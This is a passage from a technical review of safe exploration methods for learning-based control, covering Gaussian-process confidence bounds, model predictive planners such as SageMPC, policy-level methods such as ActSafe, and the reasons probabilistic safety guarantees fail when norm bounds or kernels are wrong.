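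The joint information gain avoids counting the same information twice by updating the variance after each planned reading. The standard deviation at 0.7 is initially 0.63 but would fall to 0.10 after a reading at 0.8, so a second reading at 0.7 would add only 0.36 nats. Prajapat and colleagues use this sum of updated terms in their proof that exploration ends. The controller can compute the sum before setting off, but the planner then has to update the GP inside its optimisation. *Multi-Step Gaussian Process Propagation for Adaptive Path Planning* (2026) criticises earlier path planners for ignoring how samples within the planning horizon affect the GP.

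Double counting is less harmful if the controller updates its model and replans after every reading. If a vehicle parked at 0.8, the updated model would show after one reading that little was left to learn there. But the vehicle would already have driven to 0.8, following a plan that was less informative than it seemed.

A similar remedy exists when the dynamics have a known form with a few unknown parameters. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) minimises the cost of a trajectory minus γ·ln det G, where γ is the weight given to information. G is the information Gramian, a matrix that measures how strongly the motion would reveal each combination of parameters. Suppose a drone has an unknown mass and an unknown drag coefficient, and G is diagonal with entries g₁ for mass and g₂ for drag. Then ln det G is ln g₁ + ln g₂. Doubling either entry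 adds about 0.69, whatever its size, so repeating the manoeuvre that reveals the mass adds less each time. If a plan reveals nothing about drag, g₂ is zero and ln det G is minus infinity.

This planner ignores the safety constraints while it searches for an informative trajectory, then builds a tube around the result to check whether the trajectory is safe. It may therefore produce a plan that can't be used. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) generates pairs of informative and backup policies over several horizons, so the controller has shorter alternatives to consider.

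### The early pendulum experiments

In 2018, Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC for exploration on a simulated inverted pendulum. The prior model had the same simplifications as the one in the Lyapunov experiment. They started the GP with 25 samples from the terminal safe set and fixed the confidence multiplier at 2. They scored each run by the mutual information between its samples and the unknown model error, which accounts for correlation between samples.

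In the first experiment, the controller could reset the pendulum to any state before each of 300 measurements. It chose the state and input with the largest total standard deviation among those with a safe return of at most T steps. With T = 1, it could go only one step outside the safe set and soon ran out of informative measurements. T = 4 gave the best result. At T = 5, the predicted range of final states was often too wide to fit in the terminal set, so the controller had to be more cautious.

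Short horizons gathered more information early in a run, but longer ones gathered more once the model had improved. Koller and colleagues therefore suggest lengthening the horizon when the information gained begins to level off.

The second experiment had no resets and lasted 200 steps. One version of the controller scored only the uncertainty at the next state and input. The other also planned a separate five-step "performance trajectory" and added up the uncertainty along it. This trajectory didn't have to return to the safe set, but its first input had to match that of the safe return plan, and the objective penalised deviations from that plan. The system applied only this shared first input, so the safety guarantee still held.

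The version with the extra trajectory gathered more information at every horizon except T = 1. This supports looking further ahead, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of adding up uncertainties, because the second trajectory also didn't have to satisfy the terminal constraint.

### How SageMPC plans

Prajapat and colleagues' goal-directed car, described earlier, returns to its home set after every measurement. With their full algorithm, SageMPC, the car plans its next trip from wherever it has just measured. In the one-dimensional example, the vehicle measured at 0.8 and 1.32 before driving to its goal at 1.5. It would drive 5.74 units if it returned to a fixed home at 0 after each measurement, compared with 1.5 units when it replans from where it measured.

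Each plan consists of H steps from the current state, with a measurement at step m, which is H/2 rounded down. The planner minimises

λν + dist(x_m, optimistic goal),

subject to the following conditions:

- x₀ is the current state, and each later state follows from the one before under the known dynamics.
- The states and inputs respect known limits, such as a maximum speed.
- lₙ(xₖ) ≥ 0 at every step before the last.
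- uₙ(x_m) − lₙ(x_m) ≥ ε − ν, with ν ≥ 0.
- x_H is in the home set, and the whole plan takes at most time T.

The slack variable ν measures how far the planned measurement falls short of the required uncertainty, and λ is the penalty for a shortfall. If ν is zero, the measurement satisfies the ε-threshold rule.

The planner also chooses how long each step lasts, so a measurement fixed at the middle step can still come early or late in the journey. With 80 steps and a limit of one second, the outward trip could take 0.2 seconds in 5-millisecond steps and the return 0.8 seconds in 20-millisecond steps.

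The second half of the plan is a certified return path. The car usually doesn't follow it, because it replans as soon as it has taken a measurement. But if it finds no better plan, it can follow the rest of the old one, as in SafeMPC, because the pessimistic set never shrinks in the theory. Each new planning problem therefore has at least one solution, provided that ν is allowed to be positive.

A positive ν usually means that the car can't reach any sufficiently uncertain state from its current position and still get home within time T. It may have finished exploring one side of its home set while the other side is still unexplored. It then takes the following steps:

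1. Drive back to the home set along the certified route.
2. Plan a new trip that may start anywhere in the home set.
3. Move to the start of that trip, which takes at most T_c.
4. Drive to the uncertain state and measure.

Step 2 always has a solution, because if no uncertain state were within reach of the home set, the pessimistic goal would already be as good as the optimistic one and SageMPC would have stopped. If λ is too small, the planner may accept a shortfall to measure closer to the goal, and the car then makes an unnecessary trip home. Prajapat and colleagues say the fallback is rarely needed in practice.

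SageMPC keeps the earlier guarantees on safety, finite exploration and regret. It plans the target and the route together, and its advantage comes from shorter trips. Each plan still counts the value of only one reading and ignores any others the vehicle could take on the way.

### SageMPC in simulation

Prajapat and colleagues first simulated a unicycle robot, which has five state variables and can turn on the spot. They compared three versions: one that returned the robot to its home state after every measurement, SageMPC, and SageMPC with the true Lipschitz constant of the safety function. All three used 80 steps, a limit of one second and a single home state. On each of two tasks, they ran each version 40 times, four times in each of 10 random environments.

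In the first task, the robot had to explore everything it could, and all three versions did so without a violation. SageMPC finished sooner than the version that kept returning home. Using the Lipschitz constant made SageMPC faster still, because it enlarged the pessimistic set and limited measurements to expanders.

In the second task, the robot had to get as close as possible to a random goal, which could be unsafe. Every version reached the best safe position, and the versions ranked in the same order as in the first task. The expanders helped less because a robot heading for a goal tends to measure near the edge of the safe set anyway.

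The speed comparison is more convincing than the safety evidence. Runs in the same environment differed only in their noise, which had a standard deviation of 0.0001, so the 40 runs amount to little more than 10 independent trials. Observing no violations in 10 environments is compatible with violations in up to 26 per cent of environments.

The simulations also relaxed the theory's requirements by using a multiplier of 1.73 and the current lower bound instead of the highest one so far. The second change meant that an unexpected measurement could remove part of a certified return path. The planner checked the constraint only at the steps of the plan, not between them.

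Prajapat and colleagues then simulated a car, which needs room to turn. Its home set grew with the pessimistic set, so to return safely it only had to stop on certified ground, and 25 steps were enough. The car reached its goal in a cluttered environment. No violations occurred in this simulation or in the two described earlier, one with a large obstacle and one with an unsafe goal.

One solver iteration took 9.82 milliseconds on average on a laptop processor, and the planner could use up to 20 iterations. The longest solution took 258.7 milliseconds, in the environment with the large obstacle. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 2.6 metres in that time. The guarantee assumes that the new plan is ready at the moment of the measurement, so a real car would have to slow down or follow its old return route while it computes the new plan.

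### Making the Gaussian process cheaper

Solving took longest in the run with the most data because a planner evaluates the GP many times in each optimisation, and each evaluation takes longer with more data. With N measurements, evaluating a choice of kernel parameters for a full GP takes on the order of N³ operations, and adding a measurement takes on the order of N². Faster approximations exist, but according to Jagdt and colleagues, none had an error bound that holds at all states and inputs at once, which SafeMPC's guarantee requires.

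Their method, the deterministic trigonometric feature GP (DTF-GP), builds on the fact that kernels such as the squared exponential are weighted mixtures of sine and cosine waves. It works as follows:

1. Lay a regular grid over the possible frequencies.
2. Give each frequency a weight that falls off as it would for the original kernel.
3. Keep the Q frequencies with the largest weights.
4. Fit a linear combination of their sines and cosines, plus a constant, to the data.

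The model has M = 2Q + 1 coefficients however many measurements there are, so N³ and N² become M³ and M². It can never represent a part of the function that needs the discarded frequencies, even after it has learned its own coefficients precisely. The new bound therefore has an extra term:

|g(z) − μ_N(z)| ≤ |g(z) − Pg(z)| + b_N σ_N(z),

where z is a state and input, g is the unknown model error and Pg is the part of g that the kept frequencies can represent. For the squared-exponential kernel, Jagdt and colleagues derive an explicit limit on the extra term, so an engineer can keep enough frequencies to make it negligible. The multiplier b_N also includes a correction for the discarded frequencies. In place of the information capacity, it uses the information that the actual measurements have provided, which makes it less conservative.

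The tests of DTF-GP used a simulated pendulum and the objective that sums standard deviations. Unlike most experiments described so far, they used the theoretical multiplier, with 95 per cent confidence for each of the two state variables. The required norm bound came from noise-free samples of the true model error, which an engineer would not normally have.

DTF-GP's time per planning step hardly depended on the number of initial samples, so it was faster than a full GP on large datasets. It also gathered about as much information, averaged over 50 random seeds. But both models in that comparison stayed fixed after their initial training, so nothing steered either controller away from states it had already visited. The result shows that DTF-GP can replace the full GP in planning, but it is weaker evidence of how well either explores while it learns.

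The number of frequencies is likely to limit the method to small systems. If the frequencies extend ten grid steps in every direction, the model needs about 4,200 coefficients for the pendulum problem, which has three dimensions including the input, and about 5.2 million for a six-dimensional problem.

### Choosing a whole policy with ActSafe

A controller may also have to choose a policy, a rule for acting throughout an episode, for example when random disturbances make a fixed route useless. ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) scores each policy by the model uncertainty expected along its trajectories.

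Safety has a different meaning here, where a policy is safe if its expected total cost over T steps is at most a budget d. The cost of each step is a known function of the state and input. If a collision costs 1 and ends the episode, then with d = 0.1 a policy that crashes in one episode out of ten counts as safe. The dynamics are unknown, and the engineer supplies an initial set of safe policies.

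In each episode of the exploration stage, ActSafe does the following:

1. For each policy π′ in the current safe set, find P(π′), the highest expected cost under any dynamics model that fits the confidence intervals.
2. Add a new policy π if P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d for some such π′, where D limits how much the cost can rise when the controller switches from π′ to π.
3. Choose the safe policy, together with a plausible model, that gives the largest expected sum of standard deviations along the trajectory.
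4. Run the policy for an episode and update the model.

After a set number of episodes, ActSafe stops exploring and looks for the safe policy with the highest reward. Step 3 can count the same information twice because the model stays fixed within an episode. This may waste episodes but doesn't invalidate the theorem.

The theorem assumes known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and the cost, normally distributed noise and a bounded RKHS norm. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that ActSafe runs is safe. After enough episodes, its final policy is also within ε of the best policy that repeated expansion from the initial set could certify if the dynamics were known to a precision of ε.

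The number needed may be very large, because the bound grows with at least the sixth power of T, so doubling the length of an episode multiplies the bound by 64 or more. The safe set also grows in tiny steps. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, the cost is at most 1 per step, both Lipschitz constants are 1 and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. If two policies' inputs differ by 0.001 at every step, D is 100.1, which exceeds the highest possible total cost of 100.

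According to As and colleagues, this version is hard to implement for continuous states and inputs. Their practical version accepts any policy whose worst-case cost under the current model is within the budget. They ran it with a GP model for ten episodes each on a simulated pendulum and a cart-pole. ActSafe incurred no costs while exploring, but its caution led to a lower reward afterwards. Costs were incurred by both a version that planned with only the mean prediction and OPAX, an active exploration method with no safety constraint. The tests only approximated the worst case, by taking the highest cost among a sample of predicted trajectories.

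### ActSafe with camera images

The tests with camera images are further from the theory. They used Safety-Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box while keeping its total penalty for unsafe behavior within a limit. The policy had 750,000 parameters.

| | Theorem | Image-based tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the dynamics | correct confidence intervals from a GP | several neural networks trained on the same task |
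| Worst-case cost | maximum over all plausible models | predicted cost plus a tuned multiple of the networks' disagreement |
| What is safe at the start | a given set of policies | nothing: 200,000 steps of data collection without a safety requirement |
| Safety result | every policy within the budget, with high probability | fewer violations than the other algorithms |

The warm-up period made up 4 per cent of the five million training steps. According to As and colleagues, a robot could collect the warm-up data under supervision, and a network with random initial weights can't be expected to act safely. After the warm-up, ActSafe broke the cost limit much less than three other algorithms did, though one of them, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward. The limit was a total cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode, so even a run that always respected it could include some unsafe steps.

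A second set of tests gave the robot almost no reward until it was close to success. ActSafe did far better than a version that pursued only the reward, and exceeded the cost limit once. This is good evidence that seeking uncertainty helps with difficult tasks, but it doesn't support the theorem, because nothing ensures that the networks' disagreement covers their true error. The solver that keeps policies within the cost limit also requires unbiased estimates, which As and colleagues say they cannot formally guarantee.

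### Seeking reward while exploring

ActSafe ignores the reward during its first stage, so it may perform badly until that stage ends. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SOOPER, which starts from a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on existing data. During an episode, SOOPER follows a more ambitious policy and tracks the cost so far. Before each action, it adds to that cost a pessimistic estimate of what the action would cost if the cautious policy took over afterwards. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over immediately.

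If the cost budget is 25, the cost so far is 10 and later costs are not discounted, SOOPER would allow an action with an estimated further cost of 12 (22 in total) but not one with an estimate of 16 (26 in total). The ambitious policy is trained in a learned simulation that ends whenever the cautious policy would take over, so it learns to avoid such situations if that earns more reward.

Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode stays within the budget with high probability. They also bound the total reward lost during learning, which ActSafe's theorem does not do. In their experiments, SOOPER was safer and earned more reward than the methods they compared it with. They also ran it on a real robot. The proof requires the cautious policy to be safe under every initially plausible dynamics model, so an engineer who trains that policy in a simulator needs a reliable bound on the simulator's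 error.

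## When a target judged safe turns out to be unsafe

Like SOOPER, the other methods with probabilistic guarantees need a reliable error bound, because their guarantees hold only if the confidence intervals contain the true function. If the intervals don't contain it, the system may enter an unsafe state that the model has certified as safe. Seeking out informative targets makes this more likely.

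### Why exploration runs into the model's errors

In the one-dimensional example, the first reading and a multiplier of 2 gave a safe set from −0.82 to 0.82. Under the GP, a state picked at random from this set has a 0.26 per cent chance of being unsafe. At the edge, the chance is 2.3 per cent, about nine times as high. Uncertainty sampling, expanders and ISE tend to pick targets near the edge while the safe set is growing.

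Overconfidence in the model increases the risk most at the edge of the safe set. If the true standard deviation is 1.5 times the model's estimate, the chance that a target is unsafe rises to 1.7 per cent for a random state and 9.1 per cent for one at the edge. The chance stays negligible at the centre, because the predicted value there is about 20 estimated standard deviations above the threshold.

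Predictions at the edge of the safe set also depend most on the kernel. Suppose the engineer has assumed a length scale of 1 but the true value is 0.5. At x = 0.1, the true correlation with the reading at 0 is 0.98 instead of 0.995, a negligible difference. At x = 0.82, it is 0.26 instead of 0.71, and the correct model would give this state, which the assumed model certified as safe, a 30 per cent chance of being unsafe.

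The safe set extends too far where the model overestimates q and stops short where it underestimates q. The model therefore overestimates q at a larger share of the states just inside the edge than in the safe set as a whole.

### What a practical multiplier allows

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues say that, as far as they know, all earlier implementations of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the theoretical multiplier with a heuristic. They list constants of 2, 3 and 4, although their 2 for SafeMDP corresponds to 1.41 standard deviations.

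The table shows how risk accumulates over 100 visits to the edge of the pessimistic set. The risk of each visit is the one-sided tail of a normal distribution, and the last column assumes that the visits are to different edge states with independent errors.

| Multiplier | Used in | Chance that an edge state is unsafe | Chance of at least one violation in 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | SafeMDP | 7.9% | 99.97% |
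| 1.73 | SageMPC | 4.2% | 98.6% |
| 2 | ISE | 2.3% | 90.0% |
| 3 | for comparison | 0.13% | 12.6% |

Independence is a pessimistic assumption here. Neighbouring states have similar values, so their errors tend to occur together. If 100 targets were so close that they had to be all safe or all unsafe, the chance of a violation with a multiplier of 2 would still be only 2.3 per cent. A real run falls between this case and full independence. Many targets also lie some way inside the edge, which lowers the risk.

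The total risk can't exceed the sum of the individual risks, whatever the correlation. An engineer who wants at most a 5 per cent chance of a violation in 100 visits can therefore allow 0.05 per cent per visit, which requires a multiplier of about 3.3. For 1,000 visits, the multiplier would be 3.9. A larger multiplier makes the safe set smaller. In the one-dimensional example, a multiplier of 3.3 shrinks the certified interval from ±0.82 to ±0.55.

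These figures are probabilities under the GP. They depend on the kernel being right and on the constraint being a function the GP could plausibly have generated, and a real constraint may meet neither condition.

### Violations in controlled tests

Fiedler and colleagues tested what happens when the function is fixed. They generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10, drew 10,000 noisy data sets for each, and fitted a GP with the correct kernel. They checked whether an interval of two standard deviations contained the whole function. On average, it failed for 27 per cent of the data sets. The failure rate had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions.

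An interval can fail somewhere without causing a violation, since the controller may never go there. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, using four versions with different multipliers. The fifth row shows LoSBO, their own method, which certifies states without the GP. Performance is the amount by which the value at the predicted best safe state exceeds the threshold, divided by the largest possible excess.

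| Version | Runs with a violation | Same, for the worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant multiplier of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Theoretical multiplier, norm set to 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Theoretical multiplier, norm set to 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Theoretical multiplier, norm set to 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
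| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

The column for the worst function matters most for safety, because an engineer has one machine with one constraint function. A low average failure rate over other functions does not make that machine safe if its own function is a difficult one. The theorem guarantees a failure rate of at most δ, here 1 per cent, for every function within the norm bound.

The versions with a norm of at least 10 kept this promise using a bound that an engineer can compute:

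b = B + (R/τ)·√(2(I(y; q) + ln(1/δ))).

It resembles Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula but uses the information gained from the actual measurements instead of the information capacity. In the one-dimensional example, this lowers the multiplier only from 5.55 to 5.26, because the two quantities differ little after a single measurement. The norm B is still added in full, so a norm of 10 gives a multiplier above 10. With intervals that wide, almost a third of the runs could not start exploring.

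The theoretical multiplier can also fail when the length scale is wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues set the length scale to four times its true value, they counted violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs, but only 9.43 per cent for the worst function. The overall rate can't exceed the rate for the worst function, so one of these figures must be wrong, but both are far above 1 per cent. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* also cites violations that researchers traced to misspecified GP hyperparameters.

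### Why data alone can't supply the norm

A finite set of readings taken during exploration gives at best a lower bound on the norm, because the function could take any values between and beyond them. In the one-dimensional example, the smallest norm that fits a noise-free reading of 2 at x = 0 is 2. Adding a dip of depth 10 centred at x = 5 changes the value at 0 by less than 0.0001 but raises the norm to about 10.2.

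Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that engineers can't currently derive a reliable norm bound from the prior knowledge they usually have. Choosing a very large number doesn't solve the problem, because it can prevent a run from starting, as it did in some runs. Engineers also can't tune the bound by trial and error, since the first error may destroy the machine.

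Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate an upper bound by adding an assumption about what the function does where nobody has measured it. Before each experiment, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 random functions that agree with the readings so far, up to noise, and vary randomly elsewhere.
2. Compute the norm of each function and sort the norms.
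3. Discard some of the largest norms. A statistical formula limits how many, which is just under 80 with the settings in the paper.
4. Take the largest remaining norm as B, provided it exceeds an estimate from a neural network. The network only adds caution, and the guarantee doesn't depend on it.

Tokmak and colleagues also compute norms for small cubes around the measured states. A dip at x = 5 raises the norm of the whole function but may have little effect on the norm near 0, so local norms allow narrower intervals. This helps because they expect the sharpest changes in unsafe regions, which the controller won't enter. Their earlier algorithm, *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), also combined norm estimates with local norms, but its guarantees covered only the norm estimate, not the safety of the run.

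With the paper's settings, the new guarantee is modest. At 99 per cent confidence in the estimation procedure, a whole run is safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent. In a test on 200 random functions, the estimate fell below the true norm only twice. However, Tokmak and colleagues built the test functions in much the same way as the random functions in step 1, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of function.

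The theorem assumes that the true norm and the 1,000 random norms are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the distribution that produced a real machine. The engineer accepts a prior over functions instead of guessing the norm, and an unusual machine may violate that prior.

The new method stayed safe and improved the reward in all six simulated control environments. SafeOpt frequently violated the constraint with a small norm, and with a large one it mostly explored too little or stopped early. The new method also tuned two gains of a real Furuta pendulum in 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment, though this is limited evidence of safety, as are the quadrotor's 30 flights.

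### Certifying states without the Gaussian process

LoSBO takes the norm out of the safety argument altogether. Fiedler and colleagues keep the GP for choosing targets but certify states with only a Lipschitz constant L and a bound E on the size of the noise. After a reading y at state z, the safe set gains every state x for which

y − E − L‖x − z‖ ≥ 0.

If the bounds E and L are correct, every such state is certain to be safe, because q(z) is at least y − E and q can fall no faster than L. A wrong kernel, norm or multiplier can then waste measurements but can't cause a violation.

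In the one-dimensional example, suppose the noise never exceeds 0.3 and the Lipschitz constant L is 2. The reading of 2 then certifies the states within 0.85 of the centre. The GP with the theoretical multiplier certified the states within 0.33 of the centre from its intervals alone, and within about 0.73 when the same L was added.

LoSBO is safe only if L and E are right. The 2025 paper points out that physical knowledge or an accurate simulation can sometimes supply L. Estimating L from measurements on the machine is circular, because those measurements must already be safe. In their tests, Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function and added 10 per cent. LoSBO's perfect record in those tests therefore shows that the safety argument works when L is good, but it doesn't show that engineers can find a good L.

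LoSBO also lacks a proof that it explores completely. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore properly in some pathological cases, although they saw none in their experiments.

Measurement noise can also make a safe state look unsafe. For example, a state with q = 0.05 is safe, but noise of −0.1 produces a reading of −0.05, which may trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues avoid such false alarms by setting the noise bound E to twice its true value. This shrinks the safe set, so the choice depends on how disruptive a false alarm is.

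### When the noise has heavy tails

Radar and lidar readings, network delays and some controller tests produce occasional errors far larger than a sub-Gaussian model allows. The noise may also vary with the controller settings. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* handles both problems by drawing many simulated noise samples in each round and using the largest absolute value as the bound for that round's reading. For a single unknown function, with a 1 per cent chance that the noise exceeds the bound and 99 per cent overall confidence, the algorithm needs 508 samples in the first round and 1,425 in the hundredth.

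If eᵢ is the bound for the i-th reading, the confidence multiplier after n readings is, apart from a factor below 1,

b = B + (1/τ)·√(e₁² + … + eₙ²).

If every measurement has the same noise bound, the second term grows like √n, because the formula allows for all the errors pointing in the worst direction. The posterior standard deviation at a state measured n times falls like 1/√n. These effects cancel, so the interval's half-width approaches the noise bound instead of zero. A state whose margin is smaller than the noise bound may therefore stay uncertified however often the controller measures it.

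The method works for noise that sub-Gaussian theory excludes, but the engineer must be able to sample from the true noise distribution. It still requires B, so it addresses only one of the two doubtful assumptions.

### Slack variables and calibration

Even with correct intervals, the system may reach a state in which no input meets the safety condition. The optimiser then returns no solution, and the machine receives no command. Many controllers avoid this with a slack variable, which lets the optimiser violate a condition but penalises the violation in the objective.

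*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* relaxes its safety condition. The controller requires a Lyapunov function V to fall at a set rate for every plausible model error, but permits a shortfall s ≥ 0. It chooses the input that minimises the sum of ρ·s and the squared distance from a standard stabilising input, where ρ sets the penalty on the shortfall.

The penalty ρ on the slack s has to be large enough. Suppose the standard input is 0 and the safety condition is 1 − a ≤ s. An input of a = 1 needs no slack. With ρ = 1, the optimal choice is a = 0.5 with s = 0.5, so the controller violates the original safety condition although a safe input exists. With ρ of 2 or more, it chooses a = 1. But if the actuator is limited to 0.8, s is at least 0.2 whatever the penalty, and the controller applies an input that it can't certify as safe.

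The paper's safety theorem covers only states in which s = 0 is possible. The paper also states that the solution keeps the next state in the certified set almost surely, which is a stronger claim than the theorem. A positive s can at least indicate that the guarantee no longer applies. SageMPC's slack variable is harmless by comparison, because it relaxes only how informative a measurement must be, not the safety constraint.

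The same paper shows that a GP's confidence intervals can be badly calibrated. On a simple polynomial system, nominal 95 per cent intervals from a squared-exponential kernel covered only 34 per cent of test points. A rougher Matérn kernel predicted less accurately, but its intervals covered 74.5 per cent. For one tank in a simulated water-level process, the squared-exponential intervals covered 54.3 per cent.

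The paper's remedy is to multiply the standard deviation by √γ*, choosing γ* so that the intervals cover at least 95 per cent of held-out data. The wider intervals shrink the safe set. If the errors are normally distributed, raising coverage from 34 to 95 per cent requires a standard deviation about 4.5 times as large, or a γ* of about 20.

According to the paper, calibration preserves the guarantee if the controller uses held-out data and recalibrates only between runs. This claim seems too strong, because 95 per cent coverage still allows the interval to miss the true value at one point in 20, whereas the theorem needs an interval that holds wherever the system goes. The paper lists the risk that builds up over a trajectory as a limitation.

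In the run on the polynomial system, the intervals contained the true value only 37 per cent of the time during the first three of 12 iterations, yet the system violated no constraint. A system can therefore avoid violations even while most of its intervals are wrong.

### Violations between samples

A digital controller checks the constraint only at separate instants. A car moving at 10 metres per second with 20 milliseconds between checks travels 20 centimetres unobserved. If the safety function is the distance to the nearest obstacle, it can fall by up to 10 centimetres and recover before the next check. Requiring a value of at least 10 centimetres at every check, rather than zero, therefore rules out a collision between checks. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* uses the same L·d/2 margin.

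The 2026 method for nonlinear processes adds a margin of η·Δt² to its safety condition, where Δt is the time between samples and η is a constant that the engineer must know. This margin corrects only the predicted value of V at the next sample and doesn't by itself limit V between samples.

In controller tuning, the engineer can avoid the problem by defining q as the lowest value of the constraint during the whole experiment. The sensors must then be fast enough to record it.

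### Constraints that change with time

Most methods described so far assume that q stays the same. But brakes wear, sunlit areas fall into shadow and people walk across a robot's path, so a state that was safe at the last measurement may have become unsafe.

One remedy is to treat time as another input to the GP. Suppose the kernel in the one-dimensional example is multiplied by exp(−t²/2T²) for two readings taken a time t apart. The certified states at time t after the first reading are then those with

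x² + (t/T)² ≤ 0.68.

With T = 10 hours, the safe set shrinks from ±0.82 to ±0.65 after 5 hours. After about 8.2 hours the set is empty, and the controller can't certify even the point it measured.

When safety conditions change over time, two things the earlier guarantees relied on no longer hold. First, the controller can't keep using the highest lower bound from any round, so a route home that was certified safe may lose that certification while the vehicle is away. Second, exploration need not end, because old measurements become less informative and uncertainty grows again. The controller therefore has to use some of its measurements to update what it had already learned.

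Wachi, Kajino and Munawar took this approach in 2018 with ST-SafeMDP, which models time-varying safety with a GP over space and time. Because a shrinking safe set can leave a robot with no safe action, their planner tries to keep as many safe states as possible in the worst case. TVSafeOpt, which Li and colleagues published in 2024, uses a similar kernel over space and time for safe Bayesian optimisation. Such methods have to assume how fast the constraint can change, and a sudden change, such as a landslide, violates that assumption.

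### Interrupting an experiment with a backup controller

Some failures take time to develop. A badly tuned controller doesn't drop a pendulum at once, so a second controller may still be able to catch it. SafeOpt doesn't account for this, because it treats an experiment as a single choice of parameters with a single result. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses the chance to switch controllers to test parameters that it can't certify as safe beforehand.

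This also avoids a limitation of SafeOpt, which can expand only through connected safe regions. Suppose a controller is safe with a gain between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, but unstable between 2 and 3. Starting from 1.5, SafeOpt will never find the second safe region, even if the best gain is 3.5.

GoSafe learns about pairs of controller parameters and starting states. A pair is safe if running those parameters from that state satisfies the constraint throughout. At each iteration, the algorithm takes the first of these steps that is available:

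1. Make an ordinary SafeOpt step, which tests certified parameters from the usual starting state.
2. Test a certified pair with a different starting state, to learn from which states the backup controllers work.
3. Test parameters from anywhere in the search space, while monitoring the state. If the state approaches the border of the region with a certified backup, switch to that backup.

In the example, step 2 might show that a gain of 1.5 can recover the pendulum from any tilt up to 10°. Step 3 can then try a gain of 3.5 and return to 1.5 if the tilt gets close to 10°. If no switch is necessary, GoSafe has found a new safe region and can explore it with steps 1 and 2. Without step 2, the known backup region would be small, so GoSafe would have to interrupt many experiments.

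Baumann and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the dynamics, GoSafe finds the best safe parameters in the entire search space while avoiding failures with high probability. They also demonstrated it on a real Furuta pendulum.

The errors that make the intervals wrong can also make a backup fail, because GoSafe certifies its backups with a GP, a norm bound and Lipschitz constants for both the parameters and the state. GoSafe also requires fast enough state measurements and switching, and the operator has to be able to start experiments from other states.

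Adding the state makes the search much larger. Two gains with 20 values each give 400 combinations. Adding the pendulum's four state variables on a similar grid raises that to 64 million. Sukhija and colleagues designed a later version, GoSafeOpt, to make the approach practical for higher-dimensional systems.

### Exploring when no input can be certified

Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, consider a system with no backup controller and no prior model of its dynamics. When the controller can't certify any input as safe, it tries the one that might work best and learns from the result.

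The engineer supplies a control barrier function φ, which is non-negative exactly on the safe set. The system stays safe if φ never falls faster than α·φ, where α is a positive constant, because the permitted rate shrinks to zero at the boundary. A GP model of the dynamics gives lower and upper confidence bounds for φ̇, the rate at which φ changes under each input. The controller then proceeds as follows:

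1. If some input has a lower bound on φ̇ above −α·φ + κ/2, where κ is a safety margin, apply the input of this kind that is closest to what the task requires.
2. Otherwise, apply the input with the highest upper bound on φ̇ for a short time Δt.
3. Measure how the state changed, update the GP and return to step 1.

For example, the pilot of a boat drifting towards a pier may not know which way the throttle lever is wired. Neither lever direction is certain to move the boat away, so no input passes step 1. If the pilot briefly pushes the lever forward, the boat moves slightly closer to the pier or further away, and the pilot learns from either result which way to push it.

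Step 2 abandons the rule that the controller may apply only certified inputs. Safety comes from starting far enough from the boundary and learning before the system gets there. Capone and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system stays safe and has to collect at most N measurements. These must fit into the available time:

N·Δt < κ/(α·L·v),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of φ and v is the highest speed at which the state can change. The right-hand side is the time the system would need at top speed to use up an initial margin of κ/α. The paper prints the condition as a minimum for Δt, but its explanation calls for frequent measurements, which requires a maximum.

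The required frequency can be extreme, because N must exceed

32·b²·L²·γ / (κ²·ln(1 + 1/τ²)),

where γ is the total information capacity. Take φ as the distance to a wall, so that L = 1, and let v be 10 metres per second, α be 1 per second and κ be 1 metre per second. With b = 5, γ = 10 and τ = 0.1, N is more than 1,700, and the controller needs over 17,000 measurements per second. If κ were twice as large, about 2,200 would be enough.

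In simulations of cruise control and a quadcopter, Capone and colleagues report that the method kept the system safe without any initial data. The theorem still requires a known norm bound, the right kernel and a known top speed. It also assumes that some input always achieves φ̇ ≥ −α·φ + κ, which may be hard to check without knowing the dynamics. If no such input exists, the controller may keep searching for one while the system moves towards the boundary.
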